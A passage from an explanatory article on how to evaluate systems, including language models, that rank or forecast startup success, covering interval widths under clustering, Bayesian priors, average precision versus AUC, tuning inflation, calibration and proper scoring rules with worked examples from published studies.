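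A shared year can matter a lot, since success rates in Carta's records differ widely between years. If a system made all its picks in early 2021, its precision would partly reflect the funding boom, and its interval would be too narrow as a guide to picks in other years.

A standard correction replaces the number of picks, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

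Here m is the number of picks in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the 50 picks in the earlier example came from five sectors, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of picks is 50 / 1.9, or about 26, and the interval for a precision of 10% widens from 4%–21% to 3%–27%.

If all 50 picks came from a single year with the same correlation, the effective number of picks would be only 8.5. Even thousands of picks from that year could not raise it above 10 (one divided by ρ). Adding another year to the backtest may therefore improve precision more than adding picks from a year it already covers. Comparing picks with the base rate for their own year also removes part of the problem.

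It is hard to estimate ρ from a few successes, so this calculation is best used to see how wide the interval might reasonably be. Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated data with grouped results. Clustered standard errors, a common adjustment, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage throughout.

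### Starting from the base rate

The intervals so far use only the outcomes of the picks. Bayesian methods also use a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible value of the true precision seemed before anyone saw those outcomes. The base rate is a natural centre for the prior, since we would expect a system with no skill to have that precision.

The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. It works as if we had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures, so its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After *x* successes in *n* picks, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x* and mean (*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

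For the human investors, a weak prior centred on 25% might have a = 1 and b = 3, which carries the weight of four picks. The updated mean is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 6), or 30%. A strong prior with the same mean might have a = 10 and b = 30, which carries the weight of 40 picks. The updated mean is then (10 + 2) / (40 + 6), or 26%.

The table also includes a uniform prior (a = b = 1), under which every precision from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The last two columns give the probability that the investors' true precision is above the 25% base rate, before and after taking their six investments into account.

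| Prior | Updated mean | 95% interval | Above 25%, before | Above 25%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 38% | 10% to 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Weak (1, 3) | 30% | 7% to 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Strong (10, 30) | 26% | 15% to 40% | 48% | 55% |

These intervals are easier to interpret than confidence intervals. Someone who accepts the weak prior can say there is a 95% probability that the investors' true precision lies between 7% and 60%.

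But the answer depends heavily on the prior. The strong prior gives by far the narrowest interval, yet almost none of that certainty comes from the six investments, because the prior alone already gave an interval of 13% to 39%. A fund would need good evidence for that prior, such as results from many similar investors.

The uniform prior isn't neutral, because it has a mean of 50% and starts with a 75% probability that the investors beat the base rate. Their record barely changes that probability. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for tests of language models so that strong prior beliefs don't determine the error bars. That is reasonable when a model could plausibly answer anywhere from none to all of the questions correctly, but less so when successes are rare. With a base rate of 2%, a system whose first ten picks all failed would still get an estimated precision of 8%.

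A fund can calculate the result under both a weak and a strong prior and see whether it would make the same decision. If the decisions differ, the choice depends more on the prior than on the backtest. With 200 successes in 600 picks, the two priors would give 33.3% and 32.8%, so it would hardly matter which one the fund used.

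## Judging the whole ranking, and allowing for tuning

Precision at one threshold does not reflect the order of the companies above or below it. A fund whose analysts work down a list until they run out of time also needs to know how good that order is, especially near the top. Measures of the whole ranking assess the order using every success in the data, including those below the threshold.

### Average precision by hand

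To build a precision-recall curve, evaluators start by picking only the top-ranked company, then lower the threshold one company at a time and record precision and recall at each step. Suppose a system ranks ten companies, and the two successes come second and fifth.

| Companies picked | Last company added | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Success | 50% | 50% |
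| 3 | Failure | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | Failure | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | Success | 100% | 40% |
| 10 | Failure | 100% | 20% |

The curve plots precision against recall. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the points where a success appears. Here those values are 50% and 40%, so average precision is 0.45. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the worst, with the successes ninth and tenth, would score 0.16. The area under the curve (AUC-PR) is nearly the same number but depends slightly on how the software joins the points.

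If the order is random, any number of top picks will on average contain the base-rate share of successes. The curve is then roughly flat at the base rate, so average precision is close to the base rate too. It is higher for short lists because it only counts precision at ranks where a success has just appeared. Over all possible orders of ten companies with two successes, average precision averages 0.37, so the 0.45 in the example is barely better than chance. With 1,000 companies and 200 successes, the random average is 0.205.

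### How AUC differs

The same ranking has an AUC of 0.75, because the success ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of a success and a failure. Moving the second-place success up to first would raise average precision from 0.45 to 0.70, while moving the fifth-place success up to fourth would raise it only to 0.50. Either move would raise the AUC to 0.81.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that this holds in general. They write the two measures in a similar form:

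AUC = 1 − average of F

average precision = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (F / S)

Both averages are over the successes. For each success, F is the share of all failures ranked above it, and S is the share of all companies a fund would have picked by the time it reached that success. S is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it gives each failure there more weight.

### Which measure suits rare successes

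Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that AUC can mislead when successes are rare. They tested tools that search a worm's genome for a type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but its AUC-PR was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but about twice the AUC-PR, 0.106. Accepting just 1% of the false candidates adds 134 false positives, which is more than the number of real genes, yet it barely affects a tool's AUC.

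Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) that AUC measures how well a system separates the two groups, whatever their sizes, and that low precision at a low base rate isn't an error in AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues agree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). They object to AUC-PR because it depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the ranking.

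This mixing makes average precision hard to compare between datasets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the AUC is 0.934 at two base rates, but average precision falls from 0.918 when half the cases are positive to 0.463 when 5% are. Dividing by the base rate doesn't remove the difference, because the results are 1.8 and 9.3. Richardson and colleagues show that no simple correction of this kind works. DIALECTIC's average precision therefore can't be compared with PHBench's, even as a multiple of the base rate.

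McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUC-PR is better for rare events, 167 of which cited no source for the claim. They think the choice depends on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUC when missing a success is a serious mistake, and AUC-PR when only the top candidates go on to expensive tests, as in drug discovery.

For venture screening, the fund's capacity probably matters most. A fund that can read 50 applications out of 1,000 gains nothing from a better order among the bottom 900, even if it worries more about missed companies than about wasted time. It should look at average precision and the number of successes in its top 50. AUC is still useful for showing whether the scores contain any information, and it is usually steadier when successes are few. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, sensibly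 uses average precision to choose between models and reports AUC beside it.

### DIALECTIC's ranking

Bae and colleagues report an AUC-PR of 0.2422 for DIALECTIC on the 130 companies in the final test, about 33 of which succeeded. Ranking these companies at random would give an average of about 0.28, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.04. DIALECTIC therefore scored slightly below the chance average, but well within the range expected from random ordering. It would have needed about 0.36, two standard deviations above that average, to be clearly better than chance. With only about 33 successes, the test can't rule out a small advantage over random ordering, but it gives no evidence of one.

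Bae and colleagues also describe a plot of decision scores in which successful companies "cluster at the top of the ranking". This is hard to reconcile with the test result, because average precision gives most weight to the top of the list and would have been well above the base rate if the test successes had clustered there. The plot may include the validation companies, on which DIALECTIC had a higher AUC-PR and outperformed the investors. But Bae and colleagues chose the system's settings using those companies, so the good result on them partly reflects that choice. They acknowledge that performance is sensitive to the settings and to which companies are in the sample.

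They count the full ranking as an advantage over the plain yes-or-no prompt, because a fund can choose its own cut-off. That helps only if higher-ranked companies tend to have better outcomes.

### PHBench: 144 configurations, then a separate test

PHBench has far more data, with 67,292 launches, 528 of them successes. Ihlamur and colleagues split the launches into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a company's launches in the same set so that no model was evaluated on a company it had been trained on. They tried 144 configurations of logistic regression (a simple statistical model), three methods based on decision trees, and combinations of these. The inputs were 61 features, such as votes, daily rank and number of makers.

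Their main measure was F0.5, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) at one threshold:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

F0.5 is very sensitive to the threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, picking 50 gave a precision of 10% and a recall of 25%, so F0.5 is 0.11. Picking 200 gave a precision of 5% and a recall of 50%, so F0.5 falls to 0.06. Nine runs in the PHBench log have the same average precision (0.070) and AUC (0.829), probably because they rank the launches almost identically, but their F0.5 ranges from 0.039 to 0.237.

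The final model averages the predictions of three strong configurations. The table compares it with logistic regression, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 6,753 | 13,468 |
| Successes | 53 | 103 |
| Average precision, chosen model | 0.126 (0.052 to 0.225) | 0.037 (0.024 to 0.072) |
| Average precision, logistic regression | 0.044 (0.025 to 0.095) | 0.024 (0.018 to 0.036) |
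| F0.5, chosen model | 0.284 | 0.097 |
| F0.5, logistic regression | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| AUC, chosen model | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Successes in top 50, chosen model | 8 | 5 |
| Successes in top 50, logistic regression | 5 | 1 |

The chosen model's average precision fell by 71% between validation and test, and its F0.5 by 66%. Ihlamur and colleagues attribute the fall in average precision to choosing the best of 144 configurations on only 53 successes. That is probably part of the reason, but logistic regression's average precision also fell, by 45%, which suggests that the validation launches were easier to rank. If they were easier by the same factor for both models, that alone would have reduced the chosen model's average precision from 0.126 to about 0.069, nearly two thirds of its total fall. Ihlamur and colleagues had also adjusted one of the three components to fit the validation outcomes,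 which raised the number of successes in that component's top 100 from 8 to 13.

The test result is still nearly five times the base rate, so launch data contain some information about later funding. But Ihlamur and colleagues estimate that reading the top 50 of about 2,400 launches each quarter would find about five successes, which is too high. Those 50 launches are the top 2%, equivalent to about 280 launches in the test set. Precision in the test set had already fallen from 10% in the top 50 to 6% in the top 100, so three successes a quarter would be a better guess.

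Much of the validation result also came from the boom years. The chosen model's average precision was between 0.228 and 0.376 for launches in 2020 and 2021 but below 0.025 for those in 2023 and 2024. Ihlamur and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower base rate, but the base rate fell at most threefold, while average precision fell 42-fold from 2021 to 2024. Each year had only 3 to 16 successes, so chance may explain much of the rest. The follower counts collected in 2026 may also have made older launches easier to rank.

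### Six successes against five

Ihlamur and colleagues also asked three of Google's Gemini models to estimate the probability of a Series A for each validation launch. They gave the models 11 rounded numbers about each launch, but no names, descriptions or training examples.

| Model | Average precision (95% interval) | AUC | F0.5 | Successes in top 50 | Successes in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
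| Logistic regression | 0.044 (0.025 to 0.095) | 0.825 | 0.127 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 (0.017 to 0.074) | 0.713 | 0.129 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 (0.014 to 0.045) | 0.725 | 0.057 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 (0.013 to 0.040) | 0.697 | 0.067 | 3 | 6 |

The paper describes Gemini 3 Flash as a "picker, not ranker" because it beat logistic regression in the top 50 but lost its lead further down. As the paper points out, that lead was a single launch. The 95% Wilson intervals for precision in the top 50 are 6% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4% to 21% for logistic regression, so the data can't show which is better at picking. The paper also states that all three Gemini models had a lower F0.5 than logistic regression, but Gemini 3 Flash's F0.5 was slightly higher.

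The difference in AUC, which uses all 53 successes, is stronger evidence that logistic regression ranked the whole list better. Logistic regression had a large advantage, though, because it had 47,071 labelled launches to learn from and more detailed data. The claim that the chosen model's average precision was more than three times Gemini's is weaker, because it relies on the inflated 0.126. Nobody ran the Gemini models on the test set, where the chosen model scored 0.037.

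### Why the best of many results is too high

A validation score is a configuration's true quality plus an error that depends on which companies happen to be in the validation set. The configuration with the highest score is likely to have a favourable error. Its score tends to fall on new companies because they produce a new error.

If 144 configurations are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true level. With a true average precision of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02, the best one will score about 0.09. More than half of this inflation is already present with only ten configurations, where the best score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high.

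Real configurations make similar errors because they are scored on the same companies. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the inflation shrinks to 2.6 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.8 standard errors, and the winner in the example would score about 0.057. The PHBench configurations were far from independent. Nine runs were nearly identical, and at least 14 others have an AUC of zero and seem to have failed, so the effective number of attempts was well below 144. The log doesn't contain enough information to calculate the exact inflation.

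### A smaller fall in the founder-career study

Models tuned through many experiments don't always score much lower on new data. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) ran more than 120 experiments on VCBench's founder profiles. The final model had an F0.5 of 0.303 on 900 validation founders, 81 of them successes, and 0.281 on a private test set of 4,500 founders, 405 of them successes. The organisers scored the private test set after the contest deadline. Precision hardly changed, from 33.3% to 32.8%, but recall fell from 22.2% to 18.0%.

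It probably helped that there were more validation successes than in PHBench and that the model was very simple, combining decision trees that each test only one condition. Ihlamur also checked stability by cross-validation, using each fifth of the data in turn as the validation set. This gave an average F0.5 of 0.254, so the higher validation figure already looked a little lucky.

A simple rule, picking every founder who had already sold a company or taken one public, scored a validation F0.5 of 0.289, almost as high as the final model's 0.303. The published figures imply that the rule picked 36 founders, 13 of whom succeeded, and the final model picked 54, 18 of whom succeeded. With 81 successes in the validation set, a difference of 0.014 could easily be chance, and Ihlamur doesn't report how the rule did on the private test.

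Chen and colleagues used validation data to choose the rules and thresholds for LLM-AR, the rule-writing system for founders. Its precision fell moderately, from 66.2% on validation data to 59.5% on test data. Both figures are averages over 12 ways of dividing the founders. Precision on individual validation sets ranged from 45% to 89%, so a team that had used only one could have reported a figure almost anywhere in that range.

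### Rules for a fund's own backtest

A fund should choose prompts, thresholds and settings on one set of companies, then test the final version once on another. Van Calster and colleagues also distinguish selecting a model from evaluating the selected one. If there are too few successes to split, the fund can divide the companies into five parts, tune from scratch on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. It should keep companies with the same founder in the same part.

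A paired bootstrap is better for comparing two systems than two separate intervals. The fund resamples the companies a few thousand times, calculating both systems' average precision on each sample and recording the difference. Much of the noise cancels out, as in the comparison of DealsFlow's versions. On the PHBench test set, the separate intervals for the chosen model and logistic regression overlap, but the difference in average precision is 0.013, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.039. For F0.5 the difference is 0.056, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.122. Both intervals are above zero, so the chosen model is probably better, though perhaps not by much. If a company appears several times in the data, the fund should draw whole companies, not single launches. With only three or four successes the method is unreliable, and listing where each system ranked the successful companies is more informative.

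The comparison should include at least one simple method, such as the prior-exit rule, a logistic regression on a few basic facts, or a plain prompt to the same language model. If a system with several rounds of debate can't beat these on new companies, its accuracy gives the fund no reason to pay for the debate.

Finally, the fund should report everything it tried, including abandoned prompts, other language models and alternative definitions of success. It can also estimate how much trying many configurations inflated the result. To do this, it stores every configuration's scores, then shuffles the success labels among the companies 1,000 times, each time recording the average precision of the configuration that looks best. Shuffling breaks any real link between the scores and success, so the recorded values show how high the best configuration would score by luck alone. Because the scores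 stay the same, the method accounts for the correlation between configurations and needs no new calls to the language model.

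## Checking whether scores work as probabilities

A fund needs probabilities to decide whether a company is worth its price, but DIALECTIC's decision score isn't on a probability scale. A score of 12 could correspond to a 1% or a 40% chance of success, and a fund can only find out which by comparing past companies' scores with their outcomes.

Scores between 0 and 1 can be just as misleading when read as probabilities. When Ihlamur and colleagues trained PHBench's logistic regression, they gave each success about 126 times the weight of a failure, a common way to stop a model from ignoring rare cases. The model achieved its best F0.5 at a threshold of 0.970, although fewer than 1% of launches led to a Series A. Correcting for the weights turns an output of 0.970 into a probability of about 20%.

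### Two ways to convert a score

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores and outcomes:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. For a hypothetical fund, a might be −4.3 and b 0.03. A decision score of 0 then becomes a probability of 1.3%, 12 becomes 1.9%, 50 becomes 5.7% and 100 becomes 21%.

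The ranking stays the same as long as b is positive. Converting scores to probabilities can't add information, so if the scores contain none, b will be close to zero and every company will get roughly the base rate. The companies in DIALECTIC's final test would probably each get about 25%, because the ranking there was no better than chance.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success, and it fits a series of steps rather than a particular curve. In the earlier ranking of ten companies, the second and fifth succeeded. The five lowest companies all failed, so the method gives them 0%. The fifth-ranked company succeeded but the two directly above it failed, so the success rate would fall as the score rose. The method therefore groups these three companies and gives each of them 33%. It groups the top two for the same reason and gives each 50%.

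Isotonic regression can fit relationships that a logistic curve would miss, but it also fits noise. The 0% in the example is based on five failures, and the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 5 extends up to 43%.

### How many successes a conversion needs

A conversion's reliability depends mainly on the number of successes, because failures are plentiful. For Platt scaling, the overall level of the probabilities has a standard error of about 1/√(successes) on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of b, as a share of b, is about 1/(σ × √(successes)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the successful companies' *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), and is about 0.95 for a system with an AUC of 0.75. The table gives approximate 95% ranges based on these formulas.

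| Successes | True level, relative to the estimate | Uncertainty in b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 to 1.55 times | ±46% |
| 53 | 0.76 to 1.31 times | ±28% |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 times | ±21% |
| 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 times | ±15% |

An error of 46% in b matters most for the companies a fund is most interested in. Suppose the base rate is 2% and the fitted curve gives a promising company a 20% chance. If the curve is right at 2% but b could be off by 46% in either direction, the company's real chance could be from 7% to 44%.

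Isotonic regression needs more data because it estimates each step separately. If 20 successes are split evenly across five steps, each step has four, and its true rate could plausibly be 0.3 to 2.6 times the estimate. With 200 successes, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.4 times. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least 200 successes and 200 failures for a flexible calibration curve, which is also a sensible minimum for isotonic regression. PHBench has 528 successes and VCBench has about 810, but DIALECTIC has only about 65 among its 259 companies.

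A fund with few successes can use data from related cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses hierarchical Platt scaling, which fits a separate conversion to probabilities for each source of questions but pulls them towards a common one. A fund could do the same with sectors, so that a sector with two successes wouldn't need a conversion based only on its own data.

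In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to correct another model's forecasts. The small model uses the question as well as the original forecast, and it learns from human forecasts in addition to outcomes. Its corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated than those from traditional methods. But they trained it on 7,824 resolved questions, far more than any fund could collect about its own applicants.

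### Fitting and testing on the same companies

A conversion will look better than it is if evaluators test it on the companies they used to fit it. Isotonic regression would look perfectly calibrated, because the probability on each step is the success rate of the companies on that step. Platt scaling's average probability would exactly match the companies' overall success rate, however badly it did on new companies.

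In PHBench, this error affected the ranking too. Ihlamur and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the validation outcomes, then tested the converted scores on the same outcomes. Precision in the top 100 was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the same combination of models before conversion. They acknowledge the problem and treat 0.08 as the fairer figure.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two companies, but it can raise the AUC by creating ties where the original ranking made mistakes. In the example of ten companies, the original score ranked a failure first and a success second. The conversion ties them, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.84 without any new information.

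The PHBench log shows the same effect on a single model. Platt scaling left its AUC at 0.829, while isotonic regression raised it to 0.845 and increased average precision from 0.070 to 0.074. The gains didn't carry over to the test set, where the isotonic version of the combined model had an F0.5 of 0.050, down from 0.289 on the validation launches. Part of that fall came from choosing the best of many configurations.

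A fund can avoid the error by fitting the conversion on one set of companies and checking it on another. If it has too few successes to set some aside, it can fit the conversion repeatedly, each time leaving out the company whose score it is about to convert. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses this leave-one-out method. Ihlamur and colleagues mention a similar option, cross-validation on the training launches, which contain 372 successes.

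### The average forecast

The weakest check of calibration compares the average forecast with the base rate. Multiplying the average forecast by the number of companies gives the implied number of successes. Ihlamur and colleagues report average forecasts for the three Gemini models on PHBench's 6,753 validation launches, 53 of which led to a Series A.

| Model | Average forecast | Implied successes | Range allowed by rounding |
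|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 88 | 84 to 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.005 | 34 | 30 to 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.005 | 34 | 30 to 37 |

Read as probabilities, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores predict about 1.7 times as many successes as there were, and the two newer models' scores about 0.6 times as many. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. If 88 were the right expectation, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 9, so the actual 53 would be nearly four standard deviations too low. If 34 were right, 53 would be about three standard deviations too high. Even if rounding made the gaps look as large as possible, they would still be more than two and a half standard deviations.

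These errors are surprising because the prompt included the fact that only 0.78% of launches lead to a Series A within 18 months. A model that repeated this figure every time would have implied 52.7 successes. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that Google's later training may have overcorrected for overconfidence, but they didn't test this. Passing this check would have shown little more than that the models could copy a number from the prompt.

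The average forecast can be right even when every individual forecast is wrong. If the base rate is 2%, a system that gave half of the companies 4% and the other half 0% would have the correct average, even if all the successes came from the group given 0%. The check is also weak when successes are few. If 20 of 1,000 companies succeed, any average forecast between about 1.2% and 3.1% is compatible with the result.

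### Calibration intercept and slope

A stronger check uses the spread of the forecasts as well as their average. Evaluators fit this line to companies that played no part in the conversion:

log odds of success = intercept + slope × log odds of the forecast

To measure the overall level, they first fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. It should be zero; a negative value means the forecasts are too high, and a positive value means they are too low. When successes are rare, the intercept is close to the logarithm of actual successes divided by implied successes. This approximation gives about −0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

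They then let both numbers vary. A slope of 1 means the forecasts have the right spread, a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, a slope above 1 means they are too cautious, and a slope of zero means they contain no information. Suppose the base rate is 2%, companies given a 2% chance succeed 2% of the time, and the slope is 0.5. Then about 6.7% of the companies given 20% succeed, and about 0.6% of those given 0.2%. The scores still rank the companies correctly, but an investor who trusted the 20% would overpay by a factor of three.

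This is the same calculation as Platt scaling, with the log odds of the forecast in place of the score, so the earlier table also describes its precision. With 20 successes, a well-calibrated system with an AUC of 0.75 could easily have a measured slope between 0.54 and 1.46. Ihlamur and colleagues don't report slopes, so we don't know whether the Gemini forecasts were wrong by the same factor across their whole range or only at one end.

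### Reliability diagrams and binned error

The most detailed check is a *reliability diagram*. Evaluators sort the forecasts into bins and plot each bin's success rate against its average forecast. For a calibrated system, the points lie close to the diagonal. Many papers reduce the diagram to one number, the *expected calibration error*. This is the average distance between the bins' forecasts and success rates, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

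Both are unreliable when successes are rare. If 1,000 companies with 20 successes are split into ten equal bins, each bin has two successes on average. A bin whose true rate is 2% has a 13% chance of containing none and a 32% chance of containing three or more. So even a perfectly calibrated system would have an expected calibration error of about 1.1 percentage points, more than half the base rate. A system that gave every company 1%, half the true chance, would have an error of about 1.3 points, which is too close to 1.1 for a single backtest to distinguish the two systems.

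With bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, nearly all forecasts for rare events fall into the lowest bin. The calibration error then measures little more than the difference between the average forecast and the base rate. A system could score well while giving 8% to companies with a 1% chance of success, as long as its forecasts for other companies were low enough to offset this.

With 20 successes, it is better to use two or three groups, each expected to contain a similar number of successes, and give a Wilson interval for each. In the example of 1,000 companies, the 50 picked companies had a success rate of 10% (4% to 21%) and the rest 1.6% (1.0% to 2.6%). The interval for the picked companies would show that a forecast of 60% was too high, but it could not rule out a forecast of 7% or 15%.

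### The Brier score and its three parts

The checks so far measure calibration alone. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, covers both calibration and discrimination. If companies with the same forecast form a group, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its success rate, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times (one minus the base rate), which no forecaster can change.

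Uncertainty is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The *skill score* therefore measures improvement over that forecaster:

skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty

The next table applies these formulas to the 1,000 companies, 20 of which succeeded. Where there are two forecasts, the first is for the 50 picked companies and the second is for the other 950.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
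|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 0.0892 | 0.0003 | 0.1085 | −454% |
| 0% for all | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0200 | −2.0% |
| 2% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0% |
| 10% and 1.6% | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0193 | 1.7% |

The system in the last row is perfectly calibrated and has a lift of 5, yet its Brier score is only 0.0003 better than a constant 2% forecast. Lower base rates make the differences smaller still. At PHBench's 0.78%, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0077 and always forecasting zero scores 0.0078. Either figure alone would suggest an excellent forecaster. Evaluators should therefore always report the skill score, and shouldn't be disappointed if it is only a few per cent.

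Showing that such a small improvement is real also requires many successes. In the example, the gain over always predicting 2% is about the same size as its standard error, so the Brier score can't confirm that the system is useful. The precision of the 50 picks can confirm this, because its interval starts at 4.3%, well above the base rate.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. The two scores differ mainly in how much they penalise confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

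| Forecast for a company that succeeded | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty hardly changes for forecasts below 2%, although a company with a 2% chance is 200 times as likely to succeed as one with a 0.01% chance. A fund that looks for rare successes should care about that difference, and the logarithmic score reflects it. The logarithmic score also rewards useful forecasts more. In the example of 1,000 companies, forecasting 10% and 1.6% lowers the log loss by 4.8%, from 0.0980 to 0.0934, and lowers the Brier score by 1.7%.

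The drawback of log loss is that one company can determine the result. If the useful system had given one of the 20 successes a 0.01% chance, its log loss would have been worse than that of a constant 2% forecast. A single success forecast at 0% makes log loss infinite, and isotonic regression gives 0% to every company below the lowest-ranked success in the data used to fit it. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, before they see any outcomes. They should report both scores and the largest penalty from a single company.

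### How well language models forecast real events

Language models have become much better forecasters over the past two years, at least on common questions. ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best difficulty-adjusted Brier score among the models compared fell from 0.117, for a model released in October 2024, to 0.102, for one released a year later. At the time, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026.

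AI models seem to have reached parity with superforecasters earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions.

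The newest live result is similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far from significant (p = 0.935). The points are 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so the AI team gave actual outcomes about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 18%. Logarithmic scores penalise confident mistakes heavily, so the AI team can't have made many more of them than the professionals.

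Good results on these tests don't necessarily reflect independent judgement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had access to. Good Judgment has an interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself. Ordinary seed-stage startups have no prediction markets, so a system that did well by following prices could not score them that way.

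*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them prices or web search. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models released in 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Their skill, measured as the reduction in Brier score relative to the base rate, was only 11–15%. Of two older and smaller Qwen models, one did about as well as the base rate and the other did worse.

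Li, Li and Cong treat questions resolved after June 2025 as unknown to all the Claude models, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four. Those three may have seen some of the answers, although they did no better than the fourth. Web search might have improved all the scores a little. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models forecast every match of the 2026 football World Cup before it was played, and search improved the Brier score by 0.023.

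### Useful ranking with bad probabilities

A model can rank cases usefully even when its probabilities are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. Removing unclear and already solved problems left 87. The average forecast for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine, a success rate of 10.3%.

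| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting the actual success rate would have scored 0.093. The forecasts would still have helped someone choose which problems to try first, as their AUC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, the model solved four (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

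Nine successes are too few to show how good the ranking was. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUC, and Khaitan and colleagues note that some problems had similar proofs, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The model was clearly overconfident, because bad luck can't plausibly explain nine solutions when 54 were expected. But the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the sample probably contains unusually many overestimates.

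A fund could see the same pattern if it asked a model to pick promising startups and then estimate their chances. Platt scaling can correct such probabilities because their order is roughly right and the error is mainly in their level. With nine successes, it would correct the level much better than the slope.

### From common events to events near 1%

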